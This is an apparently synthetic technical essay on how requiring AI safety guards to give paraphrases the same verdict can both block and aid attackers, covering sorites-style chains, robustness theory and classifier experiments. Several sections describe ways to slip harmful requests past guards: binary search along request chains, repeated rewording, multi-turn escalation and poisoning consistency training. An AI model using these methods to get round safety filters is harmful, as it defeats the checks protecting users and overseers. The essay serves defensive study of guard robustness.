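# Invariance Requirements as an Attack Surface for AI Safety Boundaries

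## What an invariance requirement is and how it could be exploited

Under an invariance requirement, a model must give the same verdict or answer to inputs that count as similar in meaning. Developers impose this requirement on large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and on the separate classifiers that screen their inputs and outputs. The purpose is mostly defensive, to keep users from getting around a refusal by rephrasing the request. But the same requirement might also help an attacker.

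Suppose a school gives its pupils a homework assistant. The school's policy lets the assistant explain methods and forbids it to hand over answers to set exercises. Now take five requests:

1. Explain how to solve equations like those in exercise 4.
2. Explain how to solve an equation like the one in exercise 4.
3. Explain how to solve the equation in exercise 4.
4. Show how to solve the equation in exercise 4.
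5. Solve the equation in exercise 4.

The policy clearly allows request 1 and forbids request 5. Each request differs from the one above it by only a few words, and many readers would consider any adjacent pair effectively the same. Two inputs are neighbours if they are close enough, under a chosen similarity measure, to deserve the same treatment. A chain is a sequence in which each input is a neighbour of the next. Along such a chain, an assistant that always gave neighbours the same verdict could not allow request 1 and refuse request 5.

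No real system treats all neighbouring requests alike, so the practical questions are how far training toward equal treatment opens a path from accepted requests to harmful ones, and whether that opening is larger or smaller than the one the training closes.

### How systems draw the line

The safety boundary is the line between inputs a system accepts and inputs it refuses or flags. It can differ from the reference judgement (called an "oracle" in the technical literature), which is the verdict the policy would give if applied correctly. For the homework assistant, the reference judgement changes from "allow" to "refuse" somewhere around request 3 or 4, and two teachers might well disagree about where.

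Developers can draw a safety boundary by training it into the model. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's traditional practice as training the model either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. The resulting boundary exists only in the model's weights, so the only way to find it is to send requests. Intent is also an unreliable basis for a boundary, since a model trained this way may answer a neutrally worded question and refuse a blunter request for the same information.

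OpenAI's successor method, which it used for GPT-5, scores the answer instead. The training reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, both between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. This allows the model to give part of an answer. A boundary still exists, but it now limits what an answer can contain, and an invariance requirement means that similar requests must get answers with similar amounts of risky detail.

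The other way is to use a guard model, a separate classifier that judges whether a prompt or a response is safe. A typical instruction template, reproduced in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), contains a list of unsafe categories, a conversation, and an instruction to classify only the last message with one word, "safe" or "unsafe". The verdict usually comes from a number. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) treats a guard as a function that maps a text to its probability of being safe, with a threshold of 0.5 separating the two verdicts. Developers can shift this boundary by changing the threshold. Some guards also allow changes to the policy. *SingGuard* (2026) describes one whose operators can drop, narrow or add rules while the system is running. Two requests may then belong on the same side of the boundary for one customer and on opposite sides for another, and a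 fixed measure of similarity in wording cannot account for that difference.

Deployed products often use several of these defences together. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separately counts requests that an input classifier blocks, refusals that the model writes and answers that an output filter stops. A user who sees a refusal may not know which layer produced it, and making one layer more consistent does not change the others.

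### Same meaning, same verdict

In the strict, logical sense, a paraphrase has exactly the same meaning as the original, but linguists accept much looser matches. In *What Is a Paraphrase?*, Bhagat and Hovy (2013) define a "quasi-paraphrase" as a phrase or sentence with approximately the same meaning in different words, and list 25 operations that produce one. By their standard, saying that a school's buses "seat" 40 students, "cram in" 40 students or "might accommodate" 40 students is saying the same thing. Replacing a general word with a more specific one also qualifies, as does replacing an action with its likely result in the right context. This looseness is harmless when summarising news, but it may not be for a safety policy, because what the policy allows often depends on how specific a text is and on the likely results of an action.

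Shared wording is also an unreliable guide to whether two texts mean the same thing. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives pairs that have the same meaning but no words in common ("Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do"), and shows that deleting a single "not" reverses a sentence's meaning while leaving the other words unchanged. Meaning also depends on context: "club" and "nightclub" are interchangeable unless "club" refers to a sports club. In image recognition, researchers can refer to a change too small for a person to see, but *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) points out that text has no clear equivalent. It proposes four kinds of constraint that a researcher might impose on a rewording: meaning, grammar, overlap with the original, and whether a human reader would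 find it suspicious. Any measure of similarity between texts therefore depends on someone's choice of criteria.

The requirement is easy to state once someone has chosen it. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write an invariance as f(g(x)) = f(x) for every input x, where f is the model and g is a transformation that should not affect the output, such as a paraphrase. Pinneri and Louizos require guard models to give every paraphrase of a response the same label as the original. They measure failure by the label flip rate, the share of inputs for which at least one paraphrase receives a different label.

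Developers have several reasons to want this. Ordinary users phrase the same request in different ways, and a homework assistant that helps one pupil but refuses another over a choice of verb is a bad assistant. Pres and colleagues add that sensitivity to wording distorts evaluation, because a test of what a model can do then partly measures how the tester phrased the prompt. They also want answers to stay the same when a user reveals an irrelevant opinion or background. Pinneri and Louizos see robustness to everyday variation as a precondition for withstanding deliberate attacks. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested guard models in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* and found that they fall short of this robustness, more under translation than under English rewording.

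Training for consistency is also inexpensive because it doesn't require human labelling. A developer needs to know only that two requests mean the same thing, not what the right response to either one is, and another language model can write the paraphrases and check them.

That economy is also a weakness. Neither version of the requirement refers to the reference judgement, so a guard that flags everything, or one that flags nothing, satisfies both perfectly. Pres and colleagues warn of models that avoid contradiction by being uselessly cautious, and they recommend training for consistency alongside ordinary objectives. They also describe a fuller requirement that responses stay constant within a class of requests and change in a prescribed way between classes, and they give refusal as one example. Paraphrase consistency alone covers only the first part, constancy within a class.

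### Two errors

Moving from an input that a system judges correctly to a neighbouring input can change the reference judgement, the system's verdict, both or neither.

| | Reference judgement stays the same | Reference judgement changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict stays the same** | Correct | Over-invariance |
| **Verdict changes** | Over-sensitivity | Correct |

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines the two errors formally for image classifiers. Let f be the classifier, O the reference judgement, x an input with f(x) = O(x), and x* an input within a distance ε of x. The classifier is over-sensitive on this pair if f(x*) ≠ f(x) although O(x*) = O(x), and over-invariant if f(x*) = f(x) although O(x*) ≠ O(x). The definition of over-invariance also requires that a person can still label x*, which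 rules out turning a picture into noise. Researchers usually drop O from the definition of over-sensitivity and assume that every change smaller than ε preserves the right answer. If that assumption is false, a classifier can pass the test for over-sensitivity by being over-invariant.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) called inputs that exploit the two errors "perturbation-based" and "invariance-based" adversarial examples. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, applied the same distinction to text, using the terms "fickle" and "obstinate". In one of their obstinate examples, a program that detects duplicate questions still matches two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems after "difference" is changed to "sameness" in one of them.

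Over-sensitivity and over-invariance can each cause wrong acceptances and wrong refusals at a safety boundary. Over-sensitivity may lead a guard to accept a harmful request or refuse a harmless one because it has been reworded. Over-invariance may lead it to accept a harmful request that resembles a harmless one, or to refuse a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, which is a form of over-refusal (refusing or flagging what the policy allows). Attackers benefit only from wrong acceptances, but wrong refusals are also a problem for developers, who can make a guard look robust by having it wrongly refuse more requests.

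Some developers train against both errors at once. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from Astroware AI on an open guard model, describes a written policy with 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, the developers generated benign counterparts that keep the topic and vocabulary and change only the intent. These pairs train the model to give different verdicts on similar texts, which is the opposite of paraphrase training.

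### Four ways invariance could help an attacker

The simplest exploit is inheritance, in which a harmful input gets through because the system has learned to treat it like a similar harmless one. This requires a similarity measure that groups two inputs the policy would separate, as a measure based on shared words does with requests 4 and 5 above. Part of the evidence is mathematical proof of what a given similarity measure implies. The rest comes from experiments in which researchers train a classifier to ignore small changes, alter its inputs within the permitted distance until people judge them differently, and check whether the classifier's output also changes.

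Attackers may also use verdicts to guide a search. In a decision-based attack, the attacker looks for misclassified inputs using only the system's final verdicts, not its scores or internals. Consistency could make each verdict more informative. If a chain of 1,000 requests had a single point where acceptance turned to refusal, an attacker could find it in about ten queries by testing the middle request, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on. This would not work if verdicts varied at random from one wording to the next. But where the boundary agrees with the reference judgement, every accepted request is harmless, so the attacker learns little beyond the boundary's location. The relevant experiments count how many queries an attacker needs to find a harmful input that the system accepts, ideally comparing the same system with and without robustness training.

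A multi-turn attack seeks a harmful answer over several messages, each a modest step from the last, and the model's earlier replies may shape its later ones. The link with an invariance requirement is loosest here, because the model may simply continue as it began without having been trained to treat successive turns alike. A guard that judges only the last message could also miss where the conversation is heading. This is the argument for stateful monitoring, which judges a query together with earlier queries from the same user or account. To isolate the effect of the history, an experimenter has to send the same final request twice, once on its own and once at the end of the conversation. The history might even help the attacker after a refusal. Psychologists use the term "door in the face" for opening with a large request that the other person will turn down, so that a smaller one then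 looks reasonable.

Consistency training may spread a guard model's mistake from some wordings of a harmful reply to others. It teaches a model to behave alike on related inputs, usually with its own outputs as the target. In Pinneri and Louizos's method, the guard scores each of n paraphrases, a rule combines the scores p₁ to pₙ into one target p̂, and training reduces the average gap between them, (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|. Suppose a harmful reply has five wordings, and the guard gives them safety scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. Only the last score is right. The mean is 0.68 and the median is 0.8. The rule that Pinneri and Louizos prefer adjusts the target to the skew of the scores, and it would also give about 0.8, because the lone low score looks like an outlier. Training toward any of these targets teaches the guard to accept the one wording it used to flag. If four of the five scores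 had been right, the same procedure would have corrected the fifth.

Africa and Mani (2026) argue in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that pressure toward consistency should suppress bad behaviour that is brittle under rewording and may reinforce bad behaviour that is stable. An attacker with some control over the training data might be able to cause such reinforcement deliberately. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, described the mechanism for image classifiers that learn partly from unlabelled pictures. Such a classifier predicts labels for pictures similar to those already labelled, trains on its predictions, and repeats the process with less similar pictures. An attacker can therefore plant a series of intermediate pictures that leads the classifier to mislabel a target picture. Testing for this kind of damage in a language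 model requires comparing the same model before and after consistency training. The comparison has to include harmful inputs that are close to accepted ones, since rewordings of known cases would not reveal the damage.

However, inconsistent verdicts are also exploitable, because an attacker can keep rewording a refused request until one version passes. If each rewording had an independent 2 percent chance of passing, an attacker who tried a hundred would have about an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

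## What the mathematics of similar inputs implies

A developer could prevent attacks that rely on rewording altogether by making the system give every pair of neighbouring inputs the same verdict. A short argument shows that this rule has a drawback.

### Equal verdicts along a chain

Let x₀, x₁, …, xₙ be a chain, and let f be a system that gives any two neighbours the same verdict. Then, however long the chain is, f gives every input in it the same verdict, so f(xₖ) = f(x₀) for every k from 0 to n. The proof is by induction. The claim holds for k = 0. If it holds for some k < n, then f(xₖ₊₁) = f(xₖ) = f(x₀), because xₖ₊₁ is a neighbour of xₖ.

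If the policy allows x₀ and forbids xₙ, f must misclassify at least one of them. A system that classifies both correctly must therefore give different verdicts to some pair of neighbours along the way. More data or better training won't help, because the result holds for any f that gives neighbours the same verdict.

Take eleven requests to the homework assistant, graded 0 to 10 by how much of the exercise they ask it to do. The policy allows grades 0 to 5 and forbids grades 6 to 10. Two requests are neighbours if their grades differ by at most 1, so there are ten neighbouring pairs.

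| System | Wrong verdicts | Neighbouring pairs with different verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 5 (requests 6 to 10) | 0 |
| Refuses everything | 6 (requests 0 to 5) | 0 |
| Accepts requests 0 to 7 | 2 (requests 6 and 7) | 1 |
| Follows the policy | 0 | 1 |

Only accepting everything and refusing everything satisfy the equal-verdict rule. The system that follows the policy breaks it once, between requests 5 and 6.

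How much that one breach matters depends on how strictly the developer imposes the rule. Pres and colleagues distinguish a hard constraint, which excludes every inconsistent model, from a soft one, which adds a consistency term with weight λ to the ordinary training objective. Suppose the training loss increases by 1 for each wrong verdict and by λ for each pair of neighbours with different verdicts. A system that follows the policy then has a loss of λ, and one that accepts everything has a loss of 5, so the correct system has the lower loss as long as λ is below 5.

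But real texts have far more than two neighbours. If a forbidden request has twenty allowed neighbours and λ is 0.1, refusing it adds 20 × 0.1 = 2 to the loss, while wrongly accepting it adds 1, so training would push the model to accept it. A soft penalty can therefore preserve a simple boundary and still make the model accept small pockets of forbidden requests surrounded by allowed ones.

Philosophers call the chain argument the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces it to Eubulides in the 4th century BC. The argument is that one grain of wheat is not a heap and adding a single grain never makes a heap, so a million grains are not a heap. Dean and Sanders (2025), in *From real analysis to the sorites paradox via reverse mathematics*, use a line of men, the first 1.2 metres tall and each a millimetre taller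 than the last. If an extra millimetre never makes a short man stop being short, then the last man, at 2.2 metres, is short.

The premise about the millimetre has the same form as the equal-verdict rule. The premise is hard to give up because it seems to be part of what "short" means, whereas a developer can drop the rule. Epistemicist philosophers hold that words like "heap" have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. Many people find that implausible for ordinary words, but a deterministic guard model with a threshold does have a sharp boundary. In any chain of requests that runs from an accepted one to a refused one, some particular request is the last before the verdict first changes, whether or not anyone has found it.

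Shrinking the neighbourhoods near sensitive topics does not always avoid the paradox. Dean and Sanders analyse a "covering" form of it that shows when this fails. Suppose that every point on an unbroken range has some interval around it, however small, in which the verdict stays the same. By the Heine–Borel theorem, finitely many of those intervals cover the whole range, and because they overlap, the verdict is the same throughout. Text has no unbroken range of intermediate sentences, so small enough neighbourhoods can allow the verdict to change, but they also protect against fewer rewordings.

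### Which correct answer a robustness test uses

Robustness tests usually check whether an attacker can change the verdict by altering a typical input within some radius ρ, rather than requiring equal verdicts outright. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways of scoring the result. Both count an input x as a failure if the system's verdict on some altered version z differs from the correct verdict. "Constant-in-the-ball" risk uses the correct verdict on x, while "exact-in-the-ball" risk uses the correct verdict on z.

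The chain result also holds under the constant-in-the-ball score. If the regions of radius ρ around the data points form one connected region, no system, not even a perfect classifier, can reach zero risk unless the correct verdict is the same everywhere.

On the eleven requests, with ρ = 1, the system that follows the policy fails on two (requests 5 and 6), and the system that accepts everything fails on five. With ρ = 3, the policy-following system fails on six (requests 3 to 8), while the one that accepts everything still fails on five. A developer who chose the system with fewer failures would now choose the one with no safety boundary. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives the limiting case, in which the radius covers every possible input. The best constant-in-the-ball classifier then gives every input the same verdict, while the best exact-in-the-ball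 classifier is the correct one.

The exact-in-the-ball score is better but harder to use in practice, because someone must know the correct verdict on every altered input. The constant-in-the-ball score requires only the label of the original. Gourdeau and colleagues also prove that, without assumptions about where the data come from, no non-trivial class of classifiers can be learned efficiently to the exact-in-the-ball standard, even against an attacker who can change only one bit.

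### Sameness carries over and similarity does not

If neighbouring requests always had exactly the same meaning, no chain of neighbours could lead from an allowed request to a forbidden one. Sameness of meaning is transitive, so if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Texts therefore fall into separate groups by meaning. A policy that judges requests by their meaning gives every request in a group the same verdict, so the equal-verdict rule does no damage within a group.

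Similarity above a threshold is not transitive. A common measure is cosine similarity, which represents each text as a list of numbers (a vector) and takes the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The simplest vectors count how often each word appears. Using these vectors, adjacent requests among the five homework requests that run from "Explain how to solve equations like those in exercise 4" to "Solve the equation in exercise 4" have similarities of 0.73, 0.87, 0.89 and 0.82, while the first and last have a similarity of 0.52. With a threshold of 0.7, each request counts as similar to the next, but the first does not count as similar to the last.

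Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, gives the general limit. The usual "cosine distance", 1 minus the similarity, is not a proper distance, because a detour can come out shorter than the direct route. The angle itself is a proper distance, so the angle between the ends of a chain is at most the sum of the angles of its steps. Vectors with similarity 0.9 lie about 26 degrees apart. If every step turns in the same direction, the angles add up in full:

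| Steps of similarity 0.9 | Angle from the start | Similarity to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26° | 0.90 |
| 2 | 52° | 0.62 |
| 3 | 78° | 0.22 |
| 4 | 103° | −0.23 |

Four steps can thus pass a right angle. Word counts are never negative, so a right angle is the furthest apart two texts can be, and it means they have no words in common. A stricter threshold lengthens the chain but does not rule it out. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cuts each step to about 8 degrees, so it takes twelve steps instead of four to pass a right angle.

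These figures are limits on what the geometry permits. A sensible sentence may not exist at every intermediate point, and a real chain may not keep turning the same way. The homework requests turn less than the limits allow.

### Distances that disagree with the policy

Perhaps a better measure of similarity would never put an allowed request next to a forbidden one. Tramèr and colleagues define an ideal distance as one aligned with the reference judgement O, meaning that every input lies closer to all the inputs that share its correct verdict than to any input that does not. Formally, dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) for any inputs x, x₁ and x₂ with O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x). A distance that fails this anywhere is misaligned.

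Difference in grade is a misaligned distance on the eleven requests, because request 5, which is allowed, is 1 away from the forbidden request 6 and 5 away from the allowed request 0. Pixel distance is also misaligned for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered pictures of a goldfinch that are equally far from the original in pixel distance. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other only adds random noise too faint to notice.

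They argue that if the distance is misaligned, a robustness requirement allows one of two errors. Let ε* be the distance from x to the nearest input with a different correct verdict. The distance is misaligned if, for some x, another input with the same correct verdict lies farther away than ε*. A radius smaller than ε* doesn't cover that input, so the system may misjudge it (over-sensitivity). A radius larger than ε* includes the nearest input with a different correct verdict, so the system must treat that input like x (over-invariance). For a requirement centered on request 5 to cover request 0, a developer would need a radius of 5, which also covers all five forbidden requests.

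This argument is a better reason to distrust large radii than to give up on small ones. With the larger radius, any system that judges x correctly and meets the requirement must make an error. The requirement with the smaller radius doesn't prevent an error on the distant input, but the system may still judge that input correctly for other reasons. A developer could choose a different radius for each input, but would need to know how far each one is from the policy line.

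Their Lemma 4 shows that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a classifier that is always right. A developer with an aligned distance could keep one known allowed request and one known forbidden request, and give any new request the verdict of whichever is closer. That verdict would always be correct, because an aligned distance by definition places a request closer to the example that shares its correct verdict, so the developer wouldn't need a guard model. Conversely, a developer with a perfect classifier could build an aligned distance by setting the distance between two inputs to 0 if the classifier gives them the same verdict and to 1 if it doesn't.

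Fairness researchers met the same obstacle earlier. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues proposed that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. They said that one of the most challenging parts of the scheme was justifying the assumption that the right measure of similarity is available. They suggested that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it should be open to public discussion.

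Alignment is stricter than the chain argument requires. Under an aligned distance, "Explain how to solve the equation in exercise 4" would have to be closer to "What is a fraction?" than to "Solve the equation in exercise 4". Chains could not cross the policy line as long as no allowed request was a neighbour of a forbidden one.

### Gaps between allowed and forbidden inputs

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, show that this weaker condition holds for some well-known collections of images. They call data r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart, and they measure distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the closest training images with different labels are 0.212 apart, while experimenters usually let attackers change each value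 by at most 0.031. In SVHN, a collection of house numbers, the closest are 0.094 apart, excluding three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257, and the usual limit on attackers is also 0.031.

They then prove that a classifier for r-separated data can be both fully accurate and robust. With two classes, X⁺ and X⁻, score each input by

f(x) = [dist(x, X⁻) − dist(x, X⁺)] / 2r

and let the sign of the score decide the verdict. An example from X⁺ is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the other, so it scores at least 1. Moving it by less than r changes each of the two distances by less than r, and the score by less than 1. The sign stays positive. The same reasoning works for X⁻.

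The best reason to doubt that robustness must produce errors is that the requirement applies only around labelled examples, which leaves room for the boundary between the classes. Suppose a developer has labelled requests 0 to 2 as allowed and 8 to 10 as forbidden, and demands robustness within a radius of 2. The system must accept 0 to 4 and refuse 6 to 10. All of these verdicts are correct, and the system may either accept or refuse request 5.

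But the guarantee covers only the labelled examples. If the developer has labelled only 0 to 3 and 10, and chooses a radius of 3, the labels are still far enough apart. A fully robust system must now accept requests 0 to 6, even though request 6 is forbidden. It therefore accepts a harmful request while getting every label right and withstanding every permitted change to a labelled example. Yang and colleagues point out that standard image collections are clean and mostly lack dogs that look like cats. An attacker who can write anything can target the requests that a safety dataset lacks.

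Training may also fail to find the classifier that the proof shows to exist. Yang and colleagues found that the most robust training methods left large gaps between performance on training images and on new ones. Adding dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed these gaps. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the problem to the difficulty of learning robust classifiers that generalise well.

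*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) gives a limit on how far robustness can move the boundary between classes that meet without a gap. It compares the best ordinary classifier with the best robust one when an attacker can move inputs by up to ε. The robust boundary lies within a constant times ε of the ordinary one if the ordinary boundary is smooth, and within a constant times √ε if it has corners. For ε = 0.01, these limits are constant multiples of 0.01 and 0.1, respectively.

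The result assumes that the system can learn a boundary of any shape, and that the balance of evidence shifts steadily as one crosses the boundary. For finite samples, the guarantee requires a number of examples that grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^(1.5d), where d is the number of dimensions. With ε = 0.1 and only ten dimensions, this is on the order of 10¹⁵ examples. Morris and colleagues also cite earlier proofs that, as ε shrinks, robust training favours the boundary with the smallest perimeter among equally accurate ones. This fits the example of the forbidden request with twenty allowed neighbours, since a small pocket has a long perimeter for its size.

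If inputs arrive at random, few will land in a narrow strip of errors along the boundary, but attackers can aim for it. How much they gain depends on whether requests close to the boundary in wording are also only slightly harmful. They may not be, because changing one word can make a request much more harmful.

### Limits on a score instead of a verdict

A developer can require the guard to give similar inputs similar scores. A Lipschitz limit with constant L caps how fast the score s can change by requiring |s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′) for every pair of inputs, where d is the distance between them. A small change to a request can then change its score only slightly, but a series of small changes can still add up to a large change in score.

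Suppose the eleven requests are spaced 0.1 apart, from request 0 at position 0 to request 10 at position 1. With L = 1, the safety score can fall by at most 0.1 per step. It can start at 1.0 for request 0, fall to 0.5 for request 5 and 0.4 for request 6, and end at 0 for request 10. These scores satisfy the limit everywhere and are correct at both ends. If the system accepts requests that score 0.5 or more, its verdicts match the policy exactly.

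The threshold still gives opposite verdicts to neighbouring requests 5 and 6, whose scores are only 0.1 apart. Moving it to 0.75 moves the split to requests 2 and 3, and any threshold that accepts one end and refuses the other must separate some pair of neighbours. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) proves a general version for continuous ranges of inputs. If a deterministic classifier uses both verdicts, there are arbitrarily close pairs of inputs on opposite sides of its boundary. The verdicts in each pair differ by a full 1, so no finite constant L can keep the difference between verdicts within L times the distance between inputs.

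Wu and colleagues also consider random verdicts. A system could accept each request with a probability equal to its score, so that request 5 passes 50 percent of the time and request 6 passes 40 percent of the time. Neighbouring requests then get similar treatment, but an attacker can keep trying without even rewording the request. Someone who sends request 6 three times has a 78 percent chance that it passes at least once.

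Drawing one random threshold and keeping it for all requests removes the benefit of repeating a request. Before the draw, the chance that requests 5 and 6 end up on different sides is 0.1, equal to the gap between their scores. After the draw, the system has a fixed boundary, possibly in a bad place. For example, a threshold of 0.05 would accept requests 0 to 9.

Systems can avoid the split by varying how much help they give. If an assistant gives slightly less help at each step along a series of similar requests, as the safe-completion method of Yuan and colleagues permits, neighbouring requests can get similar answers all the way from full help to none.

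A Lipschitz limit also fails if the distance metric places harmful requests too close to harmless ones. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) points out that when two training examples of different classes lie very close together, any classifier with no training errors must have a large Lipschitz constant there. With L = 1, if a harmless request scores 0.9, any request 0.1 away must score at least 0.8. If that request is harmful, the guard accepts it by a wide margin.

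### Rules that work in one direction

Attackers gain only from wrong acceptances, so a developer might let refusals spread to neighbours without letting acceptances spread. Start with a base filter that judges each request separately. A "refuse if any" rule refuses a request if the filter refuses it or any of its neighbours. An "accept if any" rule accepts a request if the filter accepts it or any of its neighbours. On the eleven requests, the two rules make these errors:

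| Base filter | Errors under "refuse if any" | Errors under "accept if any" |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | Refuses 5 | Accepts 6 |
| Correct except that it refuses 2 | Refuses 1, 2, 3 and 5 | Accepts 6 |
| Correct except that it accepts 8 | Refuses 5 | Accepts 6, 7, 8 and 9 |

Each rule corrects one kind of isolated mistake and spreads the other. "Refuse if any" removes the stray acceptance of request 8, but it turns one stray refusal into three and also refuses request 5, so security improves while over-refusal increases. "Accept if any" removes stray refusals but spreads stray acceptances, which gives attackers more requests that will be accepted.

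Neither rule's effect spreads along the whole chain, because both use the base filter's verdicts rather than their own. If the developer repeatedly used the output of "refuse if any" as the next base filter, the accepted range would shrink by one request per round. Starting from a correct filter, the system would refuse everything after six rounds.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, built a "refuse if any" system called erase-and-check. It defends against attackers who add text to a harmful prompt to get it past a safety filter. In the simplest version, the attacker adds up to d tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of the prompt. The system removes up to d tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs the filter on the full prompt and every shortened version. It refuses if the filter flags any of them. One of these versions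 must be the original harmful prompt, so if the filter catches that prompt on its own, adding up to d tokens to the end can't hide it.

With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, the system was guaranteed to catch 92 percent of a set of harmful prompts, and it correctly passed 97 percent of safe ones when it removed up to 20 tokens. With a smaller classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, the figures were 100 and 98 percent. Kumar and colleagues offer no guarantee for safe prompts, reasoning that users have little cause to make a harmless prompt look harmful. But an ordinary user can do so by accident. "Solve the equation in exercise 4: what does that instruction mean?" is a fair question for the homework assistant, and removing its ending leaves a forbidden request. Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by training the smaller classifier to treat shortened safe prompts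 as safe.

The neighbour relation here is also asymmetric. If a prompt is refused, longer prompts that begin with it are refused too, but this does not extend to shorter ones. Refusals therefore spread less widely than they would under a symmetric measure, but the guarantee covers only added text, not replaced words. Broader protection also requires more computation. If the attacker may insert d tokens at any positions in a prompt of n tokens, the number of versions to check grows like n to the power d.

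Applying the two rules in turn can cancel some of their side effects. On the eleven requests, "refuse if any" followed by "accept if any" removes the stray acceptance of request 8 and puts the boundary back between 5 and 6. The opposite order removes the stray refusal of request 2. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2021) shows that in more than one dimension, applying the two rules in turn does not always produce a boundary that is smooth on both sides at the scale of the attacker's radius. It also shows that for some problems, none of the most robust classifiers has such a boundary.

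### What a chain can do to a fixed classifier

Suppose a guard model has fixed weights, judges each message separately, and always gives the same text the same verdict. Its verdict on request 10 is f(10), whether that request comes first or after requests 0 to 9, so approaching in small steps can't turn a refusal into an acceptance. An equal-verdict rule may have caused training to produce the wrong f(10), but an attacker can exploit that error by sending request 10 directly.

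Walking the chain can still help an attacker search in a decision-based attack. It adds to what the attacker knows without changing the guard.

A chatbot that reads the whole conversation receives a different input when request 10 follows ten answered requests than when request 10 arrives alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "forced march" version of the sorites, in which a competent speaker has to classify each case in turn. Having said that two grains are not a heap, the speaker seems bound to say the same of three, and so on up to a million. A chatbot's earlier answers might similarly push it towards answering the next request, although the mathematics doesn't imply that it must.

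Training can also move a verdict along a chain, as in the poisoning attack that Carlini described. In that case, training has changed the guard between the time it classifies request 0 and the time it classifies request 10.

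## Experiments on image and text classifiers trained for robustness

The mathematics does not show how often robustness training makes a real classifier over-invariant. Researchers first measured this on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of single handwritten digits, because it was the only picture collection on which anyone had trained classifiers to withstand large changes. People rarely disagree about which digit a picture shows.

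*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* begins with a classifier that is trivially robust because it rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the digit. Most MNIST pixels are already nearly black or nearly white, so an attacker can change them by almost half the brightness range without affecting the rounded image. But the attacker can also add strokes in a grey just below the rounding threshold. A person then sees a 4 instead of a 1, but the rounding erases the new strokes, so the classifier still outputs 1.

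A second toy case shows how a test for one error can miss the other. A classifier must tell whether a point lies on the inner or the outer of two nested spheres in 500 dimensions. It measures the point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates, and it still classifies almost every ordinary test point correctly. An attacker who starts on the outer sphere can exploit over-sensitivity by moving some of the point's length into the ignored coordinates, which changes the classification although the point never leaves the sphere. The classifier is also over-invariant, because an attacker who starts on the inner sphere can add length in the ignored coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere, without changing the classification. Neither attack works from the other sphere, so the usual over-sensitivity test, run only on inner points, would find nothing wrong.

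### Changing which digit people see

Tramèr and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that makes people read a different digit. Their method doesn't use a classifier, so they could test the same altered images on every model.

One version changes as few pixels as possible. Given a picture of an 8, the program takes the training pictures of other digits and tries rotating them by up to 20 degrees, shifting them by up to 6 pixels in the 28-by-28 image, slanting them and resizing them. It keeps the result that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels, which might be a 3. Many of the differing pixels don't affect which digit a person sees, so the program groups them into clusters and tries copying every combination of clusters onto the 8. It uses a generative model (a network trained to model what real digits look like) to pick a combination that gives a convincing new digit. This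 roughly halves the number of changed pixels compared with copying all of them. The successful alterations changed 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

The other version lets every pixel change, but only by up to a set limit, or radius, of 0.3 or 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The program blends the original towards a picture of another digit until it reaches that limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 pictures by hand in an image editor that enforced the same limits.

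Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70 percent of the people who saw it gave it the same new label.

| Alteration | Share of pictures that people read as a different digit |
|---|---|
| A few pixels, automated | 55% |
| Radius 0.3, automated | 21% |
| Radius 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Radius 0.4, automated | 37% |
| Radius 0.4, by hand | 88% |

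The 55 percent figure may be slightly too high. For what appear to be the same 100 pictures, the 2019 paper reports 48 that at least 70 percent of people read as the same new digit, 34 that at least 70 percent read as the original digit, and 18 without that much agreement. The 55 percent probably includes pictures for which the new digit was only the most common answer.

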